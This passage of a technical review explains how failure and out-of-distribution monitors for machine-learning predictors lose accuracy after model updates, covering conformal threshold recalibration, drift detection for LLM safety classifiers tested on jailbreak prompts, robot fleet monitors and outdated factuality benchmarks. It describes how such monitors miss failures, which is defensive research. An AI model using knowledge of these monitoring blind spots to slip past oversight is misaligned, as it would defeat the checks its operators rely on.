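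The correction matters most for small samples. With 100 cases and a 5% target, the procedure selects the 96th-smallest score, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 4.95%. The 95th-smallest would give 5.9%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that rounding up puts the average rate below the target by less than $1/(n+1)$. A 5% target needs at least 19 cases, because with fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$ and no score in the sample is high enough to guarantee that rate. A 1% target needs at least 99 cases.

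The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn. The engineer has only one of them, and its threshold may be too high or too low. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of the rate that results. When $(n+1)\alpha$ is a whole number and there are no ties, the realised false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1, with

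$$\text{mean} = \alpha, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}$$

For a 5% target, two sizes of calibration set give these results:

| Calibration cases | Score used as threshold | Standard deviation of realised rate | Range in 95% of calibration sets | Chance of a rate above 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 190th smallest | 1.5 points | 2.4% to 8.4% | 10% |
| 1,999 | 1,900th smallest | 0.5 points | 4.1% to 6.0% | Below 0.1% |

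If two engineers each reset the threshold correctly using 199 cases, one could get 240 false alarms per 10,000 normal scenes and the other 840. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that about 1,000 cases are enough for most purposes.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of the beta distribution of coverage, while the distribution's tail shows how often an engineer will draw a bad calibration set. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) applies the same distribution to an outlier detector's threshold and recommends using it to plan how much data to collect.

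An engineer with only 199 cases can also set a stricter threshold, using the 195th-smallest score instead of the 190th. This keeps the realised rate below 5% in about 97% of calibration sets. The average rate is then 2.5%, but recall in the worked example drops from 80% to about 70%.

### Missed failures

Recalibration uses no data from failures, so it can't limit how many failures the monitor misses. Suppose the new predictor gives normal scenes the same scores as the old one, but its remaining failures look more ordinary and score 1.0 on average instead of 2.5. Recalibration leaves the threshold at 1.645. The false-alarm rate stays at its 5% target, but recall falls to 26%.

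To limit missed failures, an engineer can apply the ranking argument to failures of the new predictor. With 99 failures, setting the threshold at the 10th-smallest score misses at most 10% of future failures on average, provided they resemble those 99. A 10% limit requires at least nine failures, and a good predictor fails so rarely that even a small sample takes a lot of data to collect. The resulting threshold may also cause too many false alarms. In the example where failures score 1.0 on average, catching 90% of them requires a threshold of about −0.28, which flags 61% of normal scenes. If that is too many, no threshold can meet both the missed-failure and false-alarm targets, and the team needs a better monitor.

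### What belongs in the calibration set

The ranking argument requires the calibration cases and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. An update can break this if developers train the new predictor on recent logs that include the old calibration cases. Those scenes then usually score as more familiar, or produce smaller errors, than new scenes of the same kind. If training lowers their scores by 0.5 on average, an engineer who reuses those cases will set the threshold at 1.145 instead of 1.645. New normal scenes then cause 12.6% false alarms instead of 5%.

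Engineers therefore have to set aside calibration data before training begins, as they do with test data. They should set aside whole drives or conversations, because neighbouring frames of a training video are nearly identical.

Neighbouring frames also make a calibration set look larger than it is. Two thousand frames from ten drives contain much less information than 2,000 separate drives, so the ranges in the table don't apply to them. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem when calibrating a fixed threshold for simulated cars by taking only one random stretch from each recorded run.

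The cases also have to resemble the traffic that the monitor will see. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) built a drift detector, a program that compares a safety classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ too much. Its false-alarm rate was 4.3% on harmless prompts similar to the reference, but 23.4% on a harmless mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong ran this test with only one classifier, and the mixture came from public datasets, not from a live service.

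Leong's main experiment also shows how much false-alarm rates can vary when thresholds are set from small samples. Leong set the drift detector's threshold the same way for four classifiers, using the highest values from 50 harmless streams of prompts, and the false-alarm rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%. With 50 independent streams, a threshold at the second-highest value would give a false-alarm rate between about 0.5% and 11% in 95% of cases. Chance could therefore explain the whole spread, although the streams were not independent and Leong didn't test this explanation.

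### Reweighting old calibration cases

When conditions change and nobody has labelled new cases yet, an engineer can try to reuse the old ones. The usual method weights each old calibration case by how closely it resembles the new inputs, then takes a weighted quantile. Leong found that this failed for three of the four classifiers.

The classifiers judge whether a prompt is harmful. In this test, each gave a set of plausible labels, and the threshold decided which labels to include. The sets were meant to contain the correct label 90% of the time. Leong then replaced the harmless prompts with paraphrased harmful ones and compared the old threshold with the reweighted one. The figures are the share of sets that contained the correct label.

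| Classifier | Before the change | After, old threshold | After, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

To estimate the weights, Leong trained a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings, the lists of 768 to 4,096 numbers that represent a prompt inside each model. With so many numbers per prompt and only 300 calibration prompts, the classifier could separate old from new perfectly, so it rated every old prompt as completely unlike the new traffic. All 300 received the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, they had the same effect as no weights, and the threshold hardly moved.

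The effective sample size, a common diagnostic, made this failure look like a success. It estimates how many cases still count after weighting, and engineers normally want it to be high. Here it was about 300 out of 300 because all the weights were equal. Counting the weights at the minimum would have exposed the problem. Another check is to split the old data at random and try to tell the halves apart. For Text-Moderation, the simple classifier reached 94% accuracy on its training prompts but an AUROC of only 0.53 on held-out ones, so it had memorised differences that weren't real.

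Compressing each embedding to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised the share of correct sets on a collection of real jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The share rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. At 64 numbers, the weights for ShieldGemma collapsed again, and at 128 they collapsed for both. Leong didn't repeat the repair on the paraphrased prompts, where the losses were largest.

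All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the test changed the labels along with the wording. This is a harder case than the method was designed for. Reweighting requires the relation between an input and its correct answer to stay the same, as Gibbs and Candès explain. Updating the predictor breaks this requirement for a failure monitor because it changes which scenes count as failures, and no weighting of old cases can supply the new labels.

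### Adjusting the threshold during use

Instead of collecting a calibration set before release, an engineer can let the threshold adjust itself afterwards. Gibbs and Candès developed the standard method for intervals around a prediction. Applied to false alarms, it keeps a working level $\alpha_t$ and sets the threshold at the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of the calibration scores. After each harmless case, it updates the level:

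$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the case set off a false alarm and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a 5% target and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès use, each false alarm lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.00475, which raises the threshold. Each harmless case without an alarm raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.00025, which lowers the threshold.

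Over a long enough period, the average false-alarm rate approaches the target whatever happens to the data. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The share that did stayed near 90% over two-year windows, while a fixed rule failed badly for some stocks, such as the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

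*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream. A monitor that raised false alarms on the first 500 of 10,000 harmless cases and on none of the rest would meet a 5% target exactly.

The proof by Gibbs and Candès implies that, with these settings, the number of false alarms can exceed 5% of harmless cases by at most 11, however long the monitor runs. The method keeps to this limit by silencing the monitor if necessary. Eleven false alarms in a row from the start push $\alpha_t$ below zero, which makes the threshold infinite, and the monitor then can't raise any alarm for at least the next nine harmless cases. The proof also implies that the number can fall short of 5% by as many as 191. The monitor could therefore raise no false alarms, and possibly very few correct ones, for the first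 3,800 or so harmless cases and still satisfy the guarantee.

In the shrinking-score example, the average behaviour is better than this worst case. If the engineer keeps the old calibration scores, the false-alarm rate takes about 500 harmless cases to climb from 0.9% to 4%, and the monitor misses too many failures in the meantime. Scoring 500 fresh normal cases before release would have given roughly the right threshold from the first day. A larger step size would speed up the adjustment but make the threshold fluctuate more.

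The method also requires the outcome of every case. A stock's volatility is known the next day, but responding to a monitor's alarm can hide the outcome. If a car brakes after an alarm, nobody sees whether its original plan would have led to a collision. Robot operators can get some of this information from human interventions, but people don't intervene in every failure.

Lin and colleagues chose a quantity that can be measured whether or not the alarm sounds. Their monitor watches a simulated car's controller and uses its own forecaster to predict the car's margin over the next five time steps, meaning its distance from obstacles beyond a required minimum. Five steps later, the monitor compares the predicted margin with the actual one and records the error. It raises an alarm if the predicted margin is smaller than $C_t$, a high quantile of the recorded errors, and it adjusts the quantile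 by the same update rule. An error counts against the monitor when the forecaster overestimates the margin by more than $C_t$, so the method limits overconfidence rather than false alarms.

If the forecaster becomes less accurate, $C_t$ grows and the monitor raises more alarms, many of them false. Lin and colleagues counter this with incremental learning: they save the stretches where the forecaster was most wrong, group similar ones, and train an additional forecaster for each group. The monitor then picks the forecaster that best fits the car's recent movements. This reduces the forecasting errors, so $C_t$ can shrink again.

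Tests of the monitor used a small car in a corridor and a racing car among other vehicles. With five of the small car's 21 laser beams missing, forecasts alone caught 48% of collisions, a fixed conformal threshold caught 56%, and a version designed for limited changes in the data caught 45%. Combining online adjustment with incremental learning gave the highest recall in nearly all tests.

The guarantee is about long-run averages, but the small car drove for at most 200 steps. Over a run that long, the theory allows the forecaster's overestimate to exceed $C_t$ about 21% of the time, although the target was 10%. The experiments changed the car's sensors and surroundings but kept the same controller. The monitor would plausibly adapt to a new controller too, since it learns from the car's actual movements, but Lin and colleagues didn't test that.

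### Matching the old alarm rate

A simpler way to reset a threshold is to choose the value at which the monitor raises as many alarms as before. This needs only unlabelled traffic, and it suits teams that have a fixed number of people to review alarms. In the shrinking-score example, it would find the right threshold, 1.15, as long as anomalies were as common as before. The method goes wrong when the update also changes how often the predictor fails or the scores its failures receive.

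The table compares an old predictor with two possible successors. Harmless cases have the same scores as in the original example. All figures are per 10,000 cases, and the engineer has matched the number of alarms.

| | Old predictor | New predictor A | New predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 300 | 500 |
| Average score of failures | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Matched threshold | 1.645 | 1.27 | 1.23 |
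| Alarms | 1,254 | 1,254 | 1,254 |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| Recall | 80% | 89% | 41% |
| Missed failures | 196 | 33 | 295 |

Predictor A's failures are rarer but otherwise unchanged. To keep the number of alarms the same, the engineer has to lower the threshold, which doubles the false-alarm rate but also lets the monitor catch a larger share of the remaining failures. Predictor B fails half as often as the old one, but its failures are harder to recognise, and the monitor misses 50% more of them than before. Reviewers can't detect these differences from their workload, which is the same in all three cases.

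On the day an updated model is released, a team can set the threshold to keep the alarm rate the same as before, so that the workload stays manageable. It then has to label some of the cases that raised alarms and some that didn't to find out how well the monitor works at that threshold. Labelling only the alarms measures precision but not how many failures the monitor misses.

### Better classifiers and better OOD scores

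Recalibration does not change how the new scores rank inputs, so it matters whether a better predictor also gives better scores. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that it often does. They trained image classifiers on some classes and tested whether the classifiers' scores could distinguish images from other classes. On standard small datasets, accuracy on the familiar classes and AUROC for detecting new ones had a correlation of 0.95.

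The correlation was weaker on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Across different network architectures, it was 0.88 when the new classes resembled the familiar ones and 0.63 when they were easier to tell apart. Within the ResNet family of networks, it was at least 0.99 for both kinds of new classes. Vaze and colleagues suggest that a more accurate classifier tends to have better-calibrated confidence, so low confidence becomes a more reliable sign that an image is unfamiliar.

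Later tests found that accuracy and OOD detection are less closely related among the most accurate models. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) reports correlations between the two of 0.6 to 0.73 for most difficulty levels, but only 0.34 to 0.43 among the most accurate fifth of the models. For a team that already has a strong predictor, a further gain in accuracy is a much weaker sign of better OOD detection.

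Krumpl and colleagues then separated the effect of training from that of architecture. They tested 21 OOD detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. Up to the standard version's accuracy of 76.2%, detection tended to improve with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above that, it declined slightly (−0.08). The upward trend comes mainly from versions trained to resist adversarial images, which lowers their accuracy, so it may not apply to ordinary updates.

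These results are consistent if a larger network improves both accuracy and OOD detection, while a new training method can improve one without the other. Krumpl and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons did not separate the two effects. Training methods can still improve both. Vaze and colleagues trained a small network for longer, with more varied images and other changes, and improved both its accuracy and its detection.

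The choice of detector matters as much as the new predictor. The pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. Several detectors, including ReAct and SCALE, worked best or nearly best on the standard ResNet-50 but lost much of their advantage on networks trained with newer methods, because they rely on activation patterns that those methods change. GRAM, which uses statistical summaries from many layers, lost only 1.7% on average compared with the standard network.

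A detector that still works after a model update can be useless as a failure monitor. On familiar images, GRAM's AUROC for telling the network's errors from its correct answers was 50%, no better than chance. The network's own confidence reached an AUROC of 85% on the same task, although GRAM was better at recognising unfamiliar images across the 56 networks.

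## Updating monitor and policy together in robot deployments

Recalibration can't correct a failure classifier's outdated labels. To correct them, engineers need examples of the current predictor going wrong. Some teams collect these examples while their robots work, by having people take over when they judge that a robot is about to make a mistake. Engineers can use records of these takeovers to retrain the robot's policy, the network that turns camera images into movements, and to update its monitor at the same time.

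### A loop with a built-in delay

The loop usually runs like this:

1. Engineers train a first policy to imitate human demonstrations.
2. Robots run the policy while people watch all the time, because there is no monitor yet.
3. When someone sees a mistake coming, they take over by remote control and steer the robot out of trouble.
4. Engineers train the next policy on the collected data and train a monitor on the record of takeovers.
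5. Robots run the new policy, and people now watch only when the monitor calls them. Their takeovers provide the data for another pass through step 4.

Even with an update every round, the monitor stays one policy behind. The takeovers in round two show where the round-two policy went wrong, but the monitor trained on them watches the round-three policy. Its labels therefore go out of date, as a forecaster's do, but the next round of takeovers can correct them.

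### Sirius-Fleet

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Sirius-Fleet, which implements this loop for a group of robots that share one policy for many tasks. Its monitor has several parts, which change at different speeds.

| Part of the monitor | Data it depends on | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Robot recordings from before deployment | Never |
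| Failure classifier, one per task | Takeovers in the latest round | Every round |
| Clusters of familiar states, per task | Deployment data from all rounds | Every round |
| OOD threshold, per task | Share of the work done by people | When that share changes |

The world model compresses each camera image into an embedding and predicts the embeddings that will follow. The policy has a separate image encoder, so retraining the policy doesn't change how the monitor encodes a given image, whereas it can change the activations that an activation probe uses. However, the world model predicts only from recent images, not from the action the policy is about to take. If a new policy reacts differently to the same situation, the forecast won't reflect this until the images start to differ.

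The failure classifier takes these predicted embeddings as input. Liu and colleagues label the stretch just before each takeover as a failure, the takeover itself as human control, and everything else as normal operation. After each round they fine-tune the classifier on that round's labels only, so it reflects people's latest judgement of what is risky. This keeps the training set small. If a task has 100 runs per round and people take over in 10 of them, the classifier gets about ten new failures to learn from.

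The OOD detector groups the embeddings for each task into clusters and measures how far a predicted state lies from the nearest cluster centre. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds the $\theta$-th percentile of distances on validation data. A formula sets $\theta$ from the human intervention ratio $p_H$, which runs from 0 when the robot works alone to 1 when people control it throughout:

$$\theta = 95.2 - 17.7\,e^{-3.2\,p_H}$$

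As printed, this does the opposite of what Liu and colleagues intend. They want a looser threshold for tasks that the policy performs well, but the formula gives the 77.5th percentile when people never intervene and the 94.5th when they always do. Their plot of the curve has $1-p_H$ on its horizontal axis, and putting $1-p_H$ into the formula in place of $p_H$ produces the intended behaviour. With that correction, the threshold moves as follows:

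| Human intervention ratio | Threshold percentile | Validation states beyond the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77.5 | 22.5% |
| 50% | 91.6 | 8.4% |
| 20% | 93.8 | 6.2% |
| 10% | 94.2 | 5.8% |
| 0% | 94.5 | 5.5% |

The threshold loosens mostly while the policy is still poor, and it barely changes once people control the robot less than a fifth of the time.

### Results over three rounds

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius-Fleet on 12 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, and on 10 tasks from the Mutex benchmark with a real robot arm. Over three rounds, the success rate of the policy working alone rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on the real robot. With the monitor on and people available to help, the success rate was above 95% in both settings.

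Liu and colleagues tracked human workload with a score called the return on human effort, which divides the success rate by $1 + H/T$, where $H$ is the number of interventions and $T$ is the number of time steps. At a success rate of 96%, halving $H/T$ from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the score from 0.80 to 0.87. The score improved over the rounds, and they credit the fine-tuned monitor and its adaptive thresholds with reducing alarms and interventions. But a better policy needs less help at any threshold, and the score also rises if only the success rate improves.

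Running the same monitor with fixed and with adaptive thresholds would separate these causes. The paper's ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, cover the world model, the two detectors and the shared policy, but not the thresholds. Sirius-Fleet outperformed three earlier monitors on five RoboCasa tasks, and Liu and colleagues attribute the earlier monitors' excessive interventions or lower success to fixed thresholds. But those monitors also computed different scores and used a separate model for each task, and one of them, ThriftyDAgger, adjusts its thresholds to meet a target intervention rate. The comparison therefore supports the system as a whole but does not show how much the adaptive thresholds contributed.

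A separate test measured how well the monitor's alarms overlapped with the interventions of a person who watched every run in full.

| Task | OOD detector | Failure classifier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a coffee mug | 85.1% | 87.0% | 99.4% |
| Open a double door | 42.8% | 63.3% | 78.4% |
| Turn off a microwave | 54.9% | 50.0% | 74.5% |
| Move an object from counter to cabinet | 43.1% | 56.2% | 73.7% |
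| Turn off a tap | 11.3% | 38.8% | 45.0% |

Combining the detectors helped on every task, but two detectors that can each raise an alarm will cover more of a person's interventions than one. The paper does not give a false-alarm rate with these figures. It also does not give the overlap for each round, which would show whether the updates kept the monitor accurate as the policy changed.

### Retraining everything, and measuring at each stage

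*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) describes the predecessor of Sirius-Fleet. This system trained the policy and the monitor's forecasting model on one shared set of features, then fitted a failure classifier to those features. After each round, it retrained every part on the data from all rounds so far. The forecasting model takes the policy's proposed actions into account, so the monitor can adjust immediately when the policy's behaviour changes.

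Its thresholds, however, stayed the same in every round. The OOD detector raised an alarm when a predicted state was more than 0.06 from the nearest human demonstration. Retraining can stretch or compress the feature space, so a distance of 0.06 may be large in one round and small in the next. The labels also accumulated, so mistakes that the first policy made stayed in the training set after later policies had stopped making them.

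Neither weakness visibly hurt performance over three rounds. The table gives the success rate of the robot, monitor and human helper working together, with the number of interventions kept similar across methods. This system has no round-one figure because people watched everything in that round.

| Task | Round 2 | Round 3 | ThriftyDAgger, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 98.5% | 100% | 88.1% |
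| Threading (simulated) | 93.2% | 98.7% | 77.5% |
| Coffee pod packing (real) | 83.5% | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Gear assembly (real) | 80.0% | 82.9% | 70.0% |

These rates can rise because the policy improves, even if the monitor gets worse. Liu and colleagues also measured the monitor directly, by dividing the number of time steps that both it and a human supervisor marked as failing by the number that either marked. The monitor scored less than a third on all four tasks (0.21 to 0.32), though the best rival on each task scored lower (0.08 to 0.20). Part of the disagreement comes from timing, because an alarm a few seconds before the takeover counts as a miss. As with Sirius-Fleet, the paper doesn't repeat this measurement after each update.

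In *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) trained a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell a human expert's actions from the policy's, and updated it after every run. FIRE stops the robot if the discriminator rates its actions as unlike the expert's for a set number of steps in a row. They tested FIRE on a simulated robot arm that learned to push a block and to pick up and place objects.

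Ablett and colleagues saved the policy and the discriminator 20%, 50% and 70% of the way through training. They ran each saved policy 200 times without human help and measured how well the matching discriminator predicted failures. In most cases it did better than chance, but it didn't consistently improve with more data. Results differed from task to task, and disagreement among ten copies of the policy sometimes predicted failures better than the discriminator and sometimes worse.

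This is the most useful of the three tests for judging whether a monitor keeps up, because it measures the monitor against the current policy's actual failures at several points. It was possible only because a simulated robot can fail without breaking anything. The design may explain the lack of steady improvement. As the policy gets better at imitating the expert, the two become harder for the discriminator to tell apart. The discriminator's examples of the policy's behaviour also come from all the earlier versions, many of which failed in ways that the current one doesn't. The study did not test either explanation.

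### Mistakes that nobody corrects

All of these systems treat a human takeover as evidence that the policy was failing, and no takeover as evidence that it was doing well. But a takeover requires someone to be watching. If supervisors stop paying attention, the intervention ratio falls, and Sirius-Fleet loosens its OOD threshold as though the policy had improved.

The formula limits the harm from missed interventions. Suppose a policy needs help 20% of the time, but distracted supervisors provide it only 10% of the time. The threshold moves from the 93.8th percentile to the 94.2nd, so the detector flags 5.8% of validation states instead of 6.2%. Even if people never intervened, it would still flag 5.5%. The risk is greater with a poor policy, because a drop in the recorded intervention ratio from 100% to 50% cuts the flagged share from 22.5% to 8.4%.

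Incorrect labels are a more serious problem. Suppose a policy makes a mistake in 20 of 100 runs, the monitor alerts a supervisor in 16 of them, and the supervisor corrects 12. The other eight enter the training data as normal operation, so the failure classifier learns not to raise an alarm in those situations. The clusters of familiar states come from the same deployment data, so the OOD detector can also start to classify uncorrected mistakes as familiar. In four of the eight cases, the monitor raised no alarm, so even a perfectly attentive supervisor would not have corrected them. Retraining on this data can therefore make the monitor more likely to miss the same mistakes again.

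FIRE's threshold is more vulnerable to human inattention. The threshold is the number of suspicious steps in a row needed for an alarm, and it starts at 20. FIRE stops the robot at every alarm and asks a person whether the policy was about to fail. If the alarm was false, the threshold rises by 1. A missed failure lowers it by 3, but only if someone is watching and stops the robot by hand.

Suppose there are 30 false alarms and 10 missed failures. If the supervisor catches all ten failures, the threshold returns to its starting value, but if the supervisor catches only five, it ends 15 steps higher, at 35, which is half the length of the 70-step pushing task. Ablett and colleagues argue that the threshold will approach the full length of a task only when the policy succeeds almost every time. This is true if the supervisor is vigilant, but FIRE is meant to spare people from constant watching,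 which Ablett and colleagues say can be exhausting.

Over-cautious supervisors cause the opposite error. If they take over when the robot would have recovered alone, they tighten the monitor's threshold and label harmless situations as failures.

None of the three studies varied how closely people watched, so they offer only indirect evidence of how large these effects are. The success rate above 95% in Sirius-Fleet's tests is reassuring, but the failures that remained despite the monitor and the helpers could still be a sizeable share of the policy's mistakes. If the policy alone failed in 20% of runs, a 5% failure rate with help would mean that a quarter of those failures still happened. The tests also involved few people, with five operators for Sirius-Fleet and one per task for its predecessor. Both papers call for larger studies of how people intervene.

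An operator can use data the robots already record to check for this problem. A run that failed without a takeover is a missed mistake, and the operator can use its outcome to correct the label. Watching a random sample of runs in full, whether or not the monitor asks for help, would also let the operator estimate the true intervention ratio.

### Monitors for general-purpose robot policies

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers release new versions of these models, so an operator may replace the whole policy at once instead of improving it round by round. The monitor then has no takeovers under the new policy to learn from.

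Detailed labels make it harder to update the monitor along with the policy. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal activations of two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. They labeled when each failure began and trained the probes on the moments before it, so that the probes would learn the signs of a coming failure rather than what a failed task looks like. They also chose the alarm threshold to limit both false alarms and failures caught too late. On tasks not used for calibration, false alarms stayed within the limit in 40% to 86% of the runs in which they could certify a threshold, compared with at most 21% for rival methods.

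Those results are for new tasks and don't establish how the probe would perform on another policy. The probe reads a particular layer of a particular model, so a new version of the model could shift its inputs, as with any activation probe. Refitting it in the same way would mean collecting new runs and marking when each failure began. Podolinsky and colleagues annotated 3,180 runs for their dataset.

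*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than Sirius-Fleet, describes a monitor that depends less on the policy's internals. Its detector learns to recognise failures in camera images using a frozen, general-purpose image encoder. A second network takes the movements that the policy proposes and predicts how the detector's view of the scene will change, so the monitor can raise an alarm before the robot acts. When the researchers gave the second network movements from another run of the same task, its score on the paper's main accuracy measure, which also rewards early alarms, fell from 0.683 to 0.618, so its predictions do depend on what the policy is about to do.

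By the same score, the full monitor beat the best rival in all four combinations of policy and benchmark, by up to 12.7%. Each time, Liu and colleagues trained ReAP on runs of the policy it then monitored. They leave open how well it would transfer to another policy. A cup lying on its side looks much the same whichever policy knocked it over, so the image detector might transfer well, but a new policy could fail in ways that were not in the detector's training data.

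*Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of an upgrade. Its monitor tracks how varied the robot's recent actions are, how well each action predicts the next, and how closely the actions relate to changes in what the robot observes. If the robot freezes, its actions become less varied. If it moves as if carrying an object it failed to grasp, its actions no longer match the changes in the scene. Small networks follow each signal over time, and the monitor averages their failure probabilities.

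For a new policy, Yang and colleagues refit only the monitor's front end, a network that compresses the policy's activations to seven numbers. They train it on unlabelled runs and leave the rest of the monitor and its threshold unchanged. They trained the monitor on π0 and tested it on its successor, π0.5. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks, π0 succeeded in 82% of their runs and π0.5 in 92%.

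The table gives results on π0.5 for monitors trained on each policy. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so 0.50 is no better than chance. SAFE and FIPER are earlier monitors that read activations, and GRU-STAC measures how consistent the planned actions are.

| Monitor | AUROC, trained on π0.5 | AUROC, trained on π0 | Balanced accuracy, trained on π0.5 | Balanced accuracy, trained on π0 |
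|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-Info | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| SAFE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| SAFE, compressed activations | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| FIPER, compressed activations | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| GRU-STAC | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

SAFE was the best at ranking π0.5's runs when trained on them, but lost most of that ability when trained on π0 instead. Tri-Info's AUROC fell by only 0.04. In the FIPER row, the monitor with compressed activations still ranked failures above successes fairly well, but the threshold from π0 no longer separated them. Resetting the threshold might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

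AUROC is the more reliable measure here. Yang and colleagues computed it after cutting every run to the length of the shortest successful one, because successful and failed runs end at different times. They computed balanced accuracy without this cut, so differences in run length might raise a monitor's score. GRU-STAC had a balanced accuracy of 0.80 after the upgrade but an AUROC near chance.

Much of the benefit on this upgrade seems to come from the refitted front end. It raised SAFE's balanced accuracy from 0.50 to 0.81, and three simple measures of how the compressed actions vary reached 0.85 to 0.87 when used in place of Tri-Info. Tri-Info's signals mattered more in a harder test, which moved the monitor from π0.5 in simulation to a different policy on a real arm. Tri-Info reached 0.82 in that test, while the simple measures stayed at 0.50. In a milder test, a monitor trained on one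 version of π0.5 scored 0.72 on a second version that had also learned from clumsy demonstrations, close to the 0.73 of a monitor trained on the second version.

These tests make the transfer look slightly easier than it would be in use, because the front end trained on all the new policy's unlabelled runs, including the test runs. An operator would have to collect such runs before the monitor could work. Yang and colleagues also tried a variant that reads only the robot's executed actions and joint positions and has no front end to refit. After the upgrade from π0 to π0.5, its balanced accuracy was 0.86, compared with 0.91 for the full monitor in the same comparison. The gap was larger on the real arm with a different policy (0.73 against 0.82).

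## Why test sets built on older models mislead

A test set for a monitor usually stores a predictor's inputs and outputs, with labels marking which outputs were wrong. If an engineer updates the predictor and reruns the same text-reading monitor on the same file, the score will not change. The file contains only the old predictor's failures, so the score would be the same even if the monitor missed every failure of the new predictor.

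The same problem affects research on new monitors. A detector can set a record on an old test set by catching errors that current predictors seldom make.

### Old summaries and newer ones

Tang, Goyal and colleagues looked for this in programs that check news summaries for factual errors (*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, 2022, published at ACL in 2023). They combined nine datasets in which people had judged whether summaries matched their articles, and grouped the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. The oldest systems predate the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The middle group contains early Transformers, and the newest contains BART, PEGASUS and T5, which were the best at the time.

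The table gives balanced accuracy on summaries of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Oldest systems | Early Transformers | Newest systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3% | 76.5% | 63.3% |
| ChatGPT, asked for a yes or no | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| DAE | 69.7% | 67.9% | 59.4% |
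| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |

These six detectors, and three other ways of prompting ChatGPT, all did worse on the newest summaries than on the oldest. Tang and colleagues explain that the old systems made obvious errors, such as repeating themselves. A stale threshold can't be the cause, because the researchers set a separate threshold for each age group of summaries.

Pooling summaries from old and new systems hides the drop. The oldest systems wrote 2,166 of the 3,100 test summaries, so an average weighted by number of summaries gives QAFactEval about 76% and QuestEval about 65%. QAFactEval leads by 11 points on this average even though it trails by 2 points on the newest summaries. The 2-point gap is too small to establish that QuestEval is the better detector, but QAFactEval's large lead clearly came from the old systems' errors.

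The results differed on XSum, a collection whose summaries reword the article more freely. Most of the trained detectors did slightly better on the newest summaries there, and ChatGPT did best on the middle group. Newer outputs are therefore not always harder to check. Differences between annotators may also explain some of the changes, since the age groups draw on different datasets. Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries with opposite labels in two datasets.

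They recommended "living" benchmarks that researchers keep updating as summarizers improve. Their own newest group soon needed replacing. When Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared detectors on four test sets, the summaries by BART, PEGASUS and T5 were the oldest of the four. Another set, RAGTruth, contains outputs from models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2. *FaithBench* (2024) contains summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the balanced accuracies on three of the sets:

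| Detector | BART, PEGASUS and T5 | RAGTruth | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 82.1% | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 82.6% | 65.9% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 55.7% |
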